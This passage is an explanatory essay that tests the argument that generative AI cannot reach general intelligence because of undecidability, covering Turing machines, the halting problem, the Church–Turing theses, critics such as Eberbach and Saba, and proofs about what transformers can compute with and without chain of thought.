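# Whether generative AI can become general AI, and the argument from undecidability

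## Turing machines, undecidable problems, generative AI and general AI

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images or code and produces new material of the same kind. The best-known examples are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and the agents that companies build on them. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Many AI developers expect generative models to become general AI through scaling, which means using bigger models, more training data, and more computation for training and answering.

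Some computer scientists disagree, and one of their arguments comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a computer can answer. They argue, roughly, that general intelligence has to deal with "undecidable" problems, which no Turing machine can solve. Every generative model runs on an ordinary computer, which can do nothing that a Turing machine could not, so they conclude that no generative model, however large, will be generally intelligent. The argument depends on the exact meaning of "undecidable", which is easy to misread.

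### The Turing machine

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could determine if any given formula of logic has a proof. He first needed to define "mechanical procedure" exactly. *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) models such a procedure on a person calculating with pencil and paper.

His machine has an unlimited paper tape, marked off in squares. Each square is blank or holds one symbol from a finite list. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. A fixed table of rules tells it what to do for each combination of state and scanned symbol: write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, go into some next state. That is the entire device. Turing's first example prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever, with a blank square after each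 digit as room for rough notes. It needs four states, here labelled A to D:

| State | Scanned square | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blank | print 0, move right | B |
| B | blank | move right | C |
| C | blank | print 1, move right | D |
| D | blank | move right | A |

A Turing machine with a longer table can do arithmetic, sort lists or play chess. It would be far too slow to be practical, but speed doesn't matter in computability theory, which is only about whether the machine eventually produces the answer.

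Turing also noticed that a table of rules is a string of symbols. He devised a code that turns any table into a whole number (the little machine above becomes a 47-digit number starting with 313325). He then designed a universal machine that reads the coded table of any other machine from its tape and carries out the instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the universal machine as a bare-bones logical model of almost every modern digital computer. Since programs are strings of symbols, one program can take another as input. A program can even take itself as input, and the proof that follows depends on this.

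### Why no program can decide halting

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine, given any program p and any input x, whether p eventually stops when it runs on x. A tool that always got this right would be very useful for debugging, but a short proof shows that no such tool can exist.

Suppose somebody has written such a tool. Call it H. It accepts any p and x, always finishes, and always reports correctly either "halts" or "runs for ever". Using H as a component, write a new program D, which takes a program p as its input and does the following:

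1. D runs H to find out whether p halts when p's own text is the input.
2. If H reports "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H reports "runs for ever", D stops immediately.

Suppose D runs on its own text. If H reports that D halts on this input, D loops, and if H reports that D runs for ever, D halts. H must give one of these two reports, because by assumption it always answers, and either report is wrong. This contradicts the assumption that H never errs, so no such H exists.

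*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the argument in essentially this form. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) reduced it to a few lines of code in a letter to a journal. He recalled once hearing a proof from Turing in a railway carriage and promptly forgetting the details.

For any attempted halting predictor, the proof also shows how to construct a specific program on which that predictor either answers wrongly or never answers. No single program makes every predictor fail, because a predictor can include a line that gives the correct answer for that program. But a predictor with that line added will still fail on another program, which the same proof shows how to construct.

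Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, which is only roughly right. Hamkins and Nenu found that the paper never discusses halting, since Turing designed his machines to print digits forever. He proved that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will keep producing digits forever, and then that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. The printing question is essentially the halting problem, because we can alter any program to print a special symbol right before it stops. Stephen Kleene published the familiar self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

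### Decidable, semi-decidable and undecidable

A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, and each question in the family is an instance. "Is n a prime number?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 a prime number?" is one of its instances. A problem is decidable if a single Turing machine stops with the correct answer on every instance, and undecidable if no Turing machine does.

Some undecidable problems are still semi-decidable, meaning that a program can confirm every yes in finite time but may run for ever when the answer is no. The halting problem is semi-decidable because running a program p on input x will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does. But if p is still running after a year, it might still halt later. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026), a paper in mathematical physics, notes that a procedure that outputs yes on every yes instance, but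 may never finish on the others, establishes "only *semidecidability*, not decidability".

No program can confirm every case of running for ever. If one could, anyone could run it alongside the program that confirms every case of halting, one step of each in turn. One of them would have to finish, so the halting problem would be decidable, which it is not. Many cases of running for ever are still easy to confirm. Hamkins and Nenu point out that a program stuck in an exactly repeating loop can be detected because it returns to a configuration it has been in before. The difficult cases are programs that run for ever without repeating a configuration.

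Undecidability also arises well outside computer science. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) collects examples from many branches of mathematics, including one about floor tiles. The tiles are squares with coloured edges, they cannot be rotated, and touching edges must match in colour. The problem is to decide whether copies of a given finite set of designs can cover an infinite plane. The logician Hao Wang proposed an algorithm that alternates between searching for a repeating pattern that covers the plane and searching for a finite square that the tiles cannot fill. This works if every set that can cover the plane can do so in a repeating pattern, as Wang conjectured. But Robert Berger proved in 1966 that the tiling problem is undecidable, by encoding the halting problem in tiles. Some sets therefore cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and on those sets Wang's algorithm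 never stops.

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that any property of what a program does when it runs, rather than how it is written, is undecidable if some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, no tool can always tell whether a program computes the square of its input, because such a tool would solve the halting problem. To find out whether program p halts on input x, we could write a new program that first runs p on x, ignores the result, and then squares whatever number the user gave it. The new program computes squares exactly when p halts on x, so checking it with the tool would show whether p halts on x. The same argument works for other behaviours, which is why no program can check every piece of software against an arbitrary specification.

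### One question is never undecidable

All of these results are about infinite families of questions. A single yes-or-no question cannot be undecidable in this sense because, as Poonen explains, some algorithm outputs the correct answer, even if nobody knows which algorithm it is. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If one Turing machine just prints "yes" and another just prints "no", one of them correctly answers whether this program halts.

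The same goes for any finite collection. *Projected Entangled Pair States* (2018), a physics paper whose appendix reviews undecidability, explains that a problem with ν instances has 2^ν possible lists of yes-or-no answers, one of which is entirely correct. A program that looks up answers in that list decides the problem. A set of a thousand halting questions is therefore decidable, and so is the set of all halting questions that anybody will ever write down.

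People who work on these topics sometimes speak as if individual questions were undecidable. In *Turing or Cantor*, Eberbach (2026) argues for models of computation stronger than the Turing machine and proposes measuring how undecidable a problem is by the percentage of its instances that are undecidable. Under the standard definition, that percentage is always zero. The share of instances that a particular program gets right is a sensible related measure, but it describes the program as much as the problem, since a better program will score higher.

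One can fairly object that the "print yes" trick is unsatisfying, because a correct program is useless if nobody can tell which program is correct. People who ask a hard question want a reason to believe the answer. They want a proof, and there are also limits to what can be proved.

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem. It concerns formal systems: sets of axioms that a program could list, together with fixed rules of deduction. Suppose that such a system is free of contradictions and can express a certain amount of arithmetic. Then, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, there are statements in its language that the system can neither prove nor disprove. Logicians call these statements independent of the axioms, and stronger axioms may settle them. Poonen shows how undecidability leads to the same conclusion.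 Imagine a system that proved or disproved, correctly, every statement of the form "p halts on x". A program could then list the system's theorems one by one until the answer appeared, and that would decide the halting problem. So every system whose proofs about halting are correct leaves some halting questions open, and in fact infinitely many, since a program could carry the answers to a finite number of exceptions in a list. (Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that human minds are not machines, which is a further and much more disputed claim.)

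A single question therefore cannot be undecidable, although it can be independent of particular axioms. So to show that people do something no Turing machine can, the undecidability argument has to cover an entire infinite family of questions. Examples of hard questions that people have answered are not enough, however many there are.

### Two Church–Turing theses

People usually rely on the Church–Turing thesis to apply a theorem about Turing machines to computers or to human beings. The thesis is named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, who reached an equivalent position independently. The name now covers two quite different claims.

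According to the original thesis, which is about people following rules, a Turing machine can compute whatever an "effective" method can. Logicians call a method effective if it consists of finitely many exact instructions, produces its result in finitely many steps, and could be carried out by a person with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. Turing argued for the thesis by analysing how a human clerk works. The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, takes in only a limited number of squares at a glance, and has only finitely many relevant states of mind, so a table of rules can reproduce each step. The thesis is also supported by the fact that Church's very different definition picks out exactly the same functions. Turing did not claim to have proved the thesis. He wrote that every argument for it is at bottom an appeal to intuition, and he later described the status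 of a closely related claim as "something between a theorem and a definition". Hardly anyone disputes the original thesis today.

The physical Church–Turing thesis, in one common version, is the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch each made a claim of this kind in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as an open question and stresses that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support it, because those arguments concern human clerks rather than physics. If the thesis is false, some device might perform super-Turing computation, also called hypercomputation, for instance by containing an "oracle", an imagined component that answers halting questions on demand.

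The original Church-Turing thesis covers only methods that, by definition, require no insight or ingenuity, so it leaves open what people can achieve when they use them. Someone who believes that human intelligence goes beyond Turing machines can therefore accept the original thesis, but they have to reject the physical Church-Turing thesis if they also believe that people are finite physical systems.

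### How generative AI works

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes the text so far and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

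Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous amounts of text, repeatedly adjusting them so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training rewards useful answers, or correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming. Many current models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens become part of the input for predicting later tokens.

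An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. When the model outputs a request in an agreed format, such as to search the web or run a piece of code, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The software may also let the model save notes in files and read them back later, which gives the agent storage outside the model, much as Turing's clerk has paper. When a task calls for exact calculation, the agent can write a program and run it. An agent's abilities therefore depend on more than what the model can do in a single round.

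### What counts as general AI

There is no agreed definition of general AI. The most common one requires human-level performance across the range of intellectual tasks. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI instead defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. If it did most office jobs better than the staff but could not learn an unfamiliar board game from a short explanation, it would meet only OpenAI's. A system exactly as capable as a typical adult at everything would meet the more common definition but not OpenAI's, because it would outperform very few people at their jobs.

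Disputes about whether current models are AGI are often about what the term means. OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its Astra model, which it released on September 3, 2026. Later that month Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, asked several researchers to define the term. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates generality from level of ability. He considers the first large language models general although they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator narrow although it is superhuman. On that view AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term became popular, thinks a truly intelligent system should be far more compact than today's models and should learn better than people do from much less reading. Current models fail that standard, however many tasks they can do. The two researchers use different definitions of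 "general", but they do not obviously disagree about what the models can do.

A third kind of definition comes from theory. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's intelligence by its performance in every computable environment, meaning every situation whose behaviour a Turing machine can generate. The score of an agent π is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

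where V is the reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ, so that simple environments count for more. This is a graded scale, and an agent can score well without doing well everywhere.

If general AI had to succeed in every computable environment, no program would qualify, for much the same reason that no program decides halting. Suppose the task is to guess the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. For any program G that makes these guesses, there is an environment that computes G's next guess and then produces the other digit. This environment is computable because G is, and G guesses wrong in it every time.

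This standard rules out every program, but it probably rules out people too, so it does not tell us whether machines can match them. If the physical Church–Turing thesis is true, a Turing machine can simulate a person's guesses, and those guesses will fail in some computable environment in the same way. To show that generative AI cannot become general AI, the undecidability argument needs a definition of general intelligence that people meet, and a reason to think that meeting it takes more than a Turing machine can do.

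## The argument that general AI needs more than Turing machines

Written out step by step, the undecidability argument goes like this:

1. A generative model on a digital computer computes nothing that a Turing machine cannot.
2. No Turing machine decides an undecidable problem.
3. General intelligence must handle undecidable problems.
4. So generative AI cannot become general AI.
5. The way forward is super-Turing computation.

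Premise 2 only restates the definition of "undecidable", and the halting proof shows that undecidable problems exist. Premise 1 is also nearly uncontroversial, because a model is a program whose weights are a finite list of numbers. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis* (2024) partly disagrees. It describes language models as "(very) large finite state systems" but attributes super-Turing abilities to models that keep evolving. Most of the argument's problems are in premise 3, which has to connect a theorem about machines with what intelligent beings do. Statement 4 is the conclusion, and statement 5 is a recommendation that is useful only if somebody can build a super-Turing machine.

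### Wegner, Burgin and Eberbach

Different writers contributed different parts of the argument. The mathematical part draws heavily on the work of three computer scientists who wrote papers together: Peter Wegner of Brown University, Mark Burgin of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Eugene Eberbach, retired from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Wegner and Burgin have died, and Eberbach continues the work.

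Wegner objected that a Turing machine receives all of its input before it starts. In 1997 he introduced "interaction machines", which exchange messages with the outside world while they run. He later wrote a series of papers on this theme with Dina Goldin, including *The Church-Turing Thesis: Breaking the Myth* (2005). Burgin developed a theory of "super-recursive algorithms", which may take infinitely many steps or consult an oracle.

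In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, a 2012 paper for Turing's centenary, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin complain that computer scientists have treated the Turing machine as a "theory of everything". They point out that Hilbert in mathematics, Einstein in physics and Hegel in philosophy all wanted a complete theory and did not get one, and they see no reason why computer science should do better. They add that real computers constantly receive new input from other computers, and that many programs, such as operating systems, are not supposed to finish. They conjecture that no complete theory of computation is possible, which they jokingly suggest calling the WEB thesis, after their initials, and they don't claim to have found a complete model themselves.

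The comparison with Hilbert confuses two kinds of completeness. Hilbert wanted a method that would settle every mathematical statement. Turing introduced his machine in a paper proving that it can't settle every question. The Church–Turing thesis claims only that no other method of following rules can solve problems that a Turing machine can't, so the existence of such problems is no evidence against it. Evidence against it would be a procedure that somebody could actually carry out and that solves one of them.

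Eberbach's remarks about AI are brief and fairly mild. In his 2026 paper, he writes that computers finally seem able to pass the Turing test, but that progress on deep neural networks and language models "did not allow to achieve general artificial intelligence so far". He does not derive this claim from undecidability, but cites a volume that he edited, *Advances in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Nova, 2026). In *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024), he had predicted that computer science would soon have to solve problems that are undecidable for Turing machines, and had urgently called for a theoretical breakthrough. He also wrote there that Turing's dream of AI had come true to such a degree that people had stopped doubting it and started to fear it. Eberbach believes that computing needs to go beyond Turing machines, but he does not claim in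 either paper that generative AI can never become general.

### Human intuition as an oracle

Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, goes further and credits people with an ability that machines lack. In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, a blog post for *Communications of the ACM*, he argues from the halting problem that AI will never replace programmers. He wrote it when GPT-4 and Llama 3 were current, in reply to people who were telling the young not to bother learning to program.

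Saba starts with an AI that has written a program, A, to solve some problem. To make sure that A works, the AI has to run it under a test program, T1. If the test never finishes, the AI cannot know whether the fault is in A or in T1. It could write another program, T2, to test T1, but T2 might not finish either, and so on without end. Saba concludes that nobody can ever automate writing or testing programs. He grants that AI can help with tedious code, but dismisses any talk of "fully automating human intuition (Turing's Oracle!)" as fantasy.

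This argument doesn't work. The halting theorem rules out a tester that gives the right verdict on every possible program, but a programmer only needs to check the program they have just written, and they can write it so that it is easy to check. For example, a program that goes once through a list of a hundred names and prints each one obviously stops. A tester can also reject any program that exceeds a time limit, which will occasionally throw out a good program but never leaves the tester waiting forever. The regress would also apply to tedious code, which can loop just as original code can, yet Saba accepts that AI can write tedious code.

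Most importantly, human programmers face the same regress. They also run tests that might not finish, and they make mistakes in them. Saba's answer is that people have an oracle, but his only support for this is the remark in parentheses. Turing did not identify the oracle with intuition when he introduced it. *Are there new models of computation?* (Cockshott and Michaelson, 2007) says that he left its nature open, except for saying that "it cannot be a machine". The paper also says that when Turing discussed machine intelligence in 1950, he meant an ordinary digital computer, and he expected that a small learning program and enough teaching would make it intelligent.

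### A long road or a dead end

Sceptics sometimes claim that generative AI is a long way from becoming general AI, and sometimes that it never will. Eberbach's "so far" is compatible with either claim. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that general AI is "mathematically impossible". They argue this because they believe human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer, and not because of undecidability.

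An undecidable problem is one that no Turing machine can decide, whatever its size or speed. If general intelligence requires deciding such a problem, generative AI will never become general AI. If it doesn't, undecidability has no bearing on how far away general AI is. The claim that generative AI can become general AI, but only after a long time, therefore needs other evidence, such as how quickly models improve or which tasks they still fail.

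*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) considers it natural to presume the opposite, that generally intelligent algorithms exist, unless there is some deeper principled reason to think otherwise. That seems a reasonable default, but it doesn't answer the undecidability argument, which is meant to provide such a reason. The presumption also doesn't affect the weaker claim that training on text and code would never find such an algorithm, even if one exists.

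### Three meanings of "handle"

Whether premise 3 is plausible depends on what "handle" means. It could mean at least three things, which the halting problem illustrates:

| Meaning of "handle" | Example with the halting problem | Does premise 2 rule it out for a Turing machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every instance | Answer correctly, for every possible program and input, whether the program stops | Yes |
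| Solve many instances | Answer correctly for most of the programs that people actually write | No |
| Act sensibly without an answer | Stop a program after ten minutes and try something else | No |

People solve many instances. An experienced programmer can often see at a glance that a loop will never end. People also act sensibly without an answer, for example when they restart a frozen computer without knowing whether it would have recovered. A system that could do neither of these things would hardly count as generally intelligent, so premise 3 is plausible if "handle" means this. But then the conclusion doesn't follow, because a Turing machine can do these things too, for example by using a timer to stop a program after ten minutes.

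The conclusion does follow if "handle" means deciding every instance, but then premise 3 is unsupported. Nobody has shown that people can decide every instance of an undecidable problem, and experience suggests that they can't. Professional programmers regularly release software that freezes, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could always tell in advance that it would. The argument looks convincing mainly because it is easy to accept premise 3 in one sense of "handle" and then apply premise 2 in another.

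A Turing machine cannot settle every case, even though it has unlimited time and tape. A defender could reply that people make mistakes only because they run out of time, patience and memory, and that an ideal mathematician without these limits would eventually settle every case. The defender would then have to explain what this mathematician has that a Turing machine lacks, and why we should think that people have it.

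Eberbach's suggestions for dealing with undecidable problems mostly fit the weaker meanings. He proposes to decide particular instances, "perhaps even almost all instances", and to approximate the answers to others, and an ordinary computer can attempt both. Only his suggestion to let a computation run to infinity requires more than an ordinary computer.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises a similar problem for anyone who defines general AI as a system that can solve any problem. If "any problem" includes the undecidable ones, no algorithm can guarantee success, however much training data it has. If the definition covers only a restricted class of problems, the system is general only relative to that class. The paper also warns that one can rescue the unrestricted definition only by weakening what counts as solving a problem "to the point of vacuity". That claim seems too strong, because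 a weaker standard can still be meaningful. A tool that correctly judged whether a program halts for 99% of the programs that a software company writes would not solve the halting problem, but it would be extremely useful.

Undecidability can also be seen as a limit on people and machines alike. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), which questions whether AI will improve itself without limit, observes that "no amount of growth in performance will make undecidable problems decidable". It notes that a lot of AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that work well in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case, but predicts that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately. If so, undecidability might matter a great deal for how far AI can surpass people, but it gives no reason to think that AI will fall short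 of them.

### More problems than programs

In a counting argument, Eberbach also points out that there are more unsolvable problems than solvable ones. This might seem to rescue premise 3, because if almost all problems are undecidable, one might expect a general intelligence to run into them all the time.

The counting itself is correct and rests on a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor published in 1891. A program is a finite string of symbols, so we can imagine all programs in one endless list, the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order. Keep only the programs that answer yes or no to every instance of a problem. Then number the instances 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write each program's answers in a row. The top corner of the table might look like this:

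| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| Program 2 | no | **no** | yes | yes |
| Program 3 | yes | yes | **yes** | no |
| Program 4 | no | yes | no | **no** |

Reversing every answer on the diagonal (yes, no, yes, no) gives a new row that begins no, yes, no, yes. Any endless row of answers defines a decision problem, but no program in the table solves this one, because program 1 gets instance 1 wrong, program 2 gets instance 2 wrong, and so on. A list can contain all programs, but the same method produces a problem missing from any list of decision problems. Problems therefore form a larger infinity than programs, and in that sense almost all problems are undecidable.

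But a description of a problem is also a finite string of symbols, so in any language with exact meanings we can list all the descriptions just as we listed the programs. The same trick then shows that almost all problems have no description in that language. Nobody could ask a person or a machine to solve such a problem, because there would be no way to state it. At most, somebody could come across a finite number of its instances, and every finite collection is decidable. Almost all of the surplus problems that Eberbach counts are therefore ones that no person or machine will ever face.

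This also means that counting can't show that any problem we care about is undecidable. The problems people can describe can be put in a list, and so can the programs, so counting doesn't rule out a program for every describable problem. We know that halting and tiling are undecidable from proofs about those specific problems. Eberbach overlooks this when he presents Turing's result as little more than matching machines with whole numbers and problems with the larger infinity of real numbers.

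Super-Turing machines would also leave almost all problems unsolved. Even if a computer had an oracle for the halting problem, its programs would still be finite strings, and there are far more problems than finite strings. If failing to solve most problems disqualified a machine from general intelligence, this computer would be disqualified too.

### An argument against all software

Premise 1 is as true of a chess program or a spreadsheet as of a language model, and premises 2 and 3 aren't about neural networks, training data or token prediction. So if the argument is sound, it rules out general intelligence in every digital program, including those nobody has thought of yet.

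The undecidability argument would even rule out general intelligence in a complete simulation of a human brain. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* suggests that the American supercomputer Frontier could in theory run such a simulation, if computing power is all that general intelligence takes. A defender of the argument has to answer that no simulation could reproduce everything the brain does, which would mean that the physical Church–Turing thesis is false. That is a much bigger claim than scepticism about chatbots, and many sceptics would not want to make it.

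The argument therefore gives no reason to prefer another kind of software to generative AI. Saba recommends adding symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit facts and rules. But a Turing machine works by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules, so his halting argument would count against symbolic AI as much as against language models. Saba makes other objections to neural networks in his post in Communications of the ACM, for instance that they have no notion of distinct objects and cannot explain their outputs. Those might be good reasons to want symbolic AI, but they are unrelated to undecidability.

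Eberbach's preferred alternative is evolutionary computation, in which programs improve over generations through random variation and selection. He grants that with finitely many generations, such a system is no more powerful than an ordinary machine. He argues that with infinitely many it could solve undecidable problems, but he expects the same of a neural network with infinitely many layers. So on his own account, the extra power comes from making the machine infinite, and a neural network would be an equally good starting point.

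Interaction with the world doesn't count against generative AI in particular either. In a reply to Wegner and Eberbach, Cockshott and Michaelson imagine a computer that learns from a person at a keyboard while a device records every keystroke on tape. A second, identical computer that starts with the same program and reads the tape goes through the same states and produces the same output. Interaction gives the machine more information, but doesn't let it do anything with that information that an ordinary computer could not. Wegner and Eberbach might answer that the information itself could be uncomputable, since they believe robots deal with environments that no Turing machine can generate. Even if that is true, AI agents also receive information from users, websites and instruments, so they would benefit too.

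*Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022) concludes that human-level general intelligence requires quantum computation, but a quantum computer would not meet the demand in premise 3. Quantum computers may turn out to be much faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, but Cockshott and Michaelson cite David Deutsch's result that quantum computers would not compute anything a Turing machine cannot. A quantum computer therefore can't decide the halting problem, whatever else it might contribute to general AI.

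As for the hypothetical machines of statement 5, Wegner and colleagues prove that an infinite chain of very simple machines could decide any problem, but they describe their proof as "not effectively constructive but existential". Building the chain for an undecidable problem would require already knowing the answers.

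## What generative models can compute

Premise 1 of the undecidability argument is that a generative model on a digital computer can compute only what a Turing machine can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows this for the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It describes a Turing machine that does a transformer's arithmetic. The machine stores on its tapes the numbers computed for earlier tokens, and for each new token it goes through them one by one, multiplying and adding. If the input has n tokens and the transformer writes t more, the machine needs roughly n² + t² steps, so the simulation time grows only quadratically.

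That puts an upper limit on what a single model can compute. But models might fall well short of the limit, which would give sceptics an objection to generative AI that doesn't apply to software in general. A long succession of models might also be able to do more than any one of them. *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, by the computer scientists Jiří Wiedermann and Jan van Leeuwen, deals with both possibilities.

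### A fixed model has finitely many states

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen start with a single trained model whose weights no longer change. They compare it with a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads an input and writes an output but has no tape for storing intermediate results. Its only memory is its current state, which is one of finitely many.

Their Theorem 1 is that for every fixed model, some finite-state transducer produces exactly the same output. The weights take up a finite number of bits, and the model can only read a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 256,000 tokens, the number of different texts that can fill the window has about 1.28 million digits. A table could in principle list the next token for each of these texts. Nobody could ever build the table, but it is finite. (The theorem assumes that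 the model always continues the same text in the same way. The random numbers that chatbots use to pick tokens normally come from another deterministic program with finitely many states.)

Theorem 2 is a partial converse. For any finite-state transducer and any length n, some fixed model matches the transducer on all inputs of up to n symbols. The proof treats each rule of the transducer, such as "in state 3, on reading b, write x and go to state 5", as a word, so the model only has to predict the next word. Theorem 3 combines the two results to show that, within the limits of the context window, fixed models and finite-state transducers are equally powerful.

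Theorem 4 is about Turing machines that use a limited amount of tape. Each "word" is a snapshot of the machine that records the contents of the tape, the position of the head and the current state. A computation is then a sentence in which each word determines the next, and a model that has learned which snapshot follows which can continue the sentence until the machine stops. The drawback is that the vocabulary has to include every possible snapshot. A tape of only 100 squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, has more than 10³⁰ possible contents.

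Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that "No LLM is Turing complete". A Turing-complete system can carry out the computation of any Turing machine, and some computations need more tape than any given model has room for. This is correct, but it is equally true of a laptop, which has a fixed amount of memory and so, like an LLM, has finitely many states. People treat laptops as Turing machines anyway, because the memory is large and they can add more.

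For the same reason, having finitely many states explains very little about what models do badly. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen suggest that it helps to explain why models are weak at simple arithmetic and planning, but a pocket calculator has far fewer states than a language model and still adds numbers correctly. If transformers have a distinctive weakness, it must come from how they organise their calculations.

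### One pass through the network

A transformer represents each token of its input as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between positions, and a small network then processes each position separately. A longer input adds more positions to process in parallel, but it doesn't add any layers. So when a transformer has to answer immediately, it can only perform a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input is.

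Complexity theorists study calculations of this shape using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, whatever the length of the input. The circuits may get wider for longer inputs, within limits, and their gates are AND, OR, NOT and "majority", which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what has been proved about which problems transformers can solve. A transformer that answers in one pass can only solve problems in TC0, provided that the numbers inside it have about log n bits for an input of length n. That is enough precision to number the positions in the input, since 20 bits can count to a million. If the precision stays fixed while inputs grow, the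 transformer can only solve problems in a smaller class, whose circuits have no majority gates, and it cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s.

TC0 circuits can solve some problems that seem to need many sequential steps, such as parity, the problem of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Going through the string and changing the answer at every 1 takes as many steps as there are bits. A shallow circuit can instead use one row of gates to check, all at the same time, whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. A majority gate with some constant extra inputs can make each of these checks. For the string 101101, the first four gates output 1 and the last two output 0, so there are exactly four 1s. A couple more layers pick out this number and check whether it is odd. A million-bit string needs about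 a million counting gates, but no more layers than a short one.

Whether a transformer can do the same depends on its details. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proves that a transformer without any information about positions cannot solve parity. Its output depends only on the proportions of the different symbols, so it must give the same answer for "ab" as for "aabb", although one string has an odd number of a's and the other an even number. Real transformers get information about positions, so this obstacle doesn't affect them.

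A shell game is harder than parity. A ball is under one of five cups in a row, someone swaps pairs of cups n times, and the problem is to say where the ball ends up. Counting no longer helps, because the order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3, but the same two swaps in reverse order take it to position 2. A theorem that David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that TC0 contains this problem only if it also contains all of NC1, an apparently larger class whose circuits may slowly get deeper as the input grows. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 does not contain all of NC1. If they are right, for every transformer of this kind there is some number of swaps beyond which it cannot reliably find the ball in one pass.

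Similar results exist for more useful tasks. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width cannot directly answer arithmetic problems or solve systems of linear equations of every size. *Let Me Think!* (2025) applies the same reasoning to deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. All of these results rest on unproved conjectures. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody even knows whether TC0 contains every problem that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

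The limits also concern inputs of unlimited length, and they are much less restrictive than they seem for realistic lengths. One can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the ball one swap at a time. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of this, and a million take twenty. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses a construction of this type to prove that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine in one pass if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. So in principle a network with a hundred layers could follow a very long shuffle.

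### Writing out the steps

Language models rarely have to answer in one pass, because they can write intermediate steps first, a technique called chain of thought. This makes the shell game easy. Suppose the ball starts in position 1 and the model writes down its position after every swap:

| Swap | Previous position | Position written |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 |
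| 3 and 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

For each row, the model needs only the last position it wrote and the next swap in the list, so a step is no harder after a million swaps than after five. Merrill and Sabharwal prove more generally that a suitable transformer can simulate any finite-state machine on an input of n symbols by writing n + 1 tokens.

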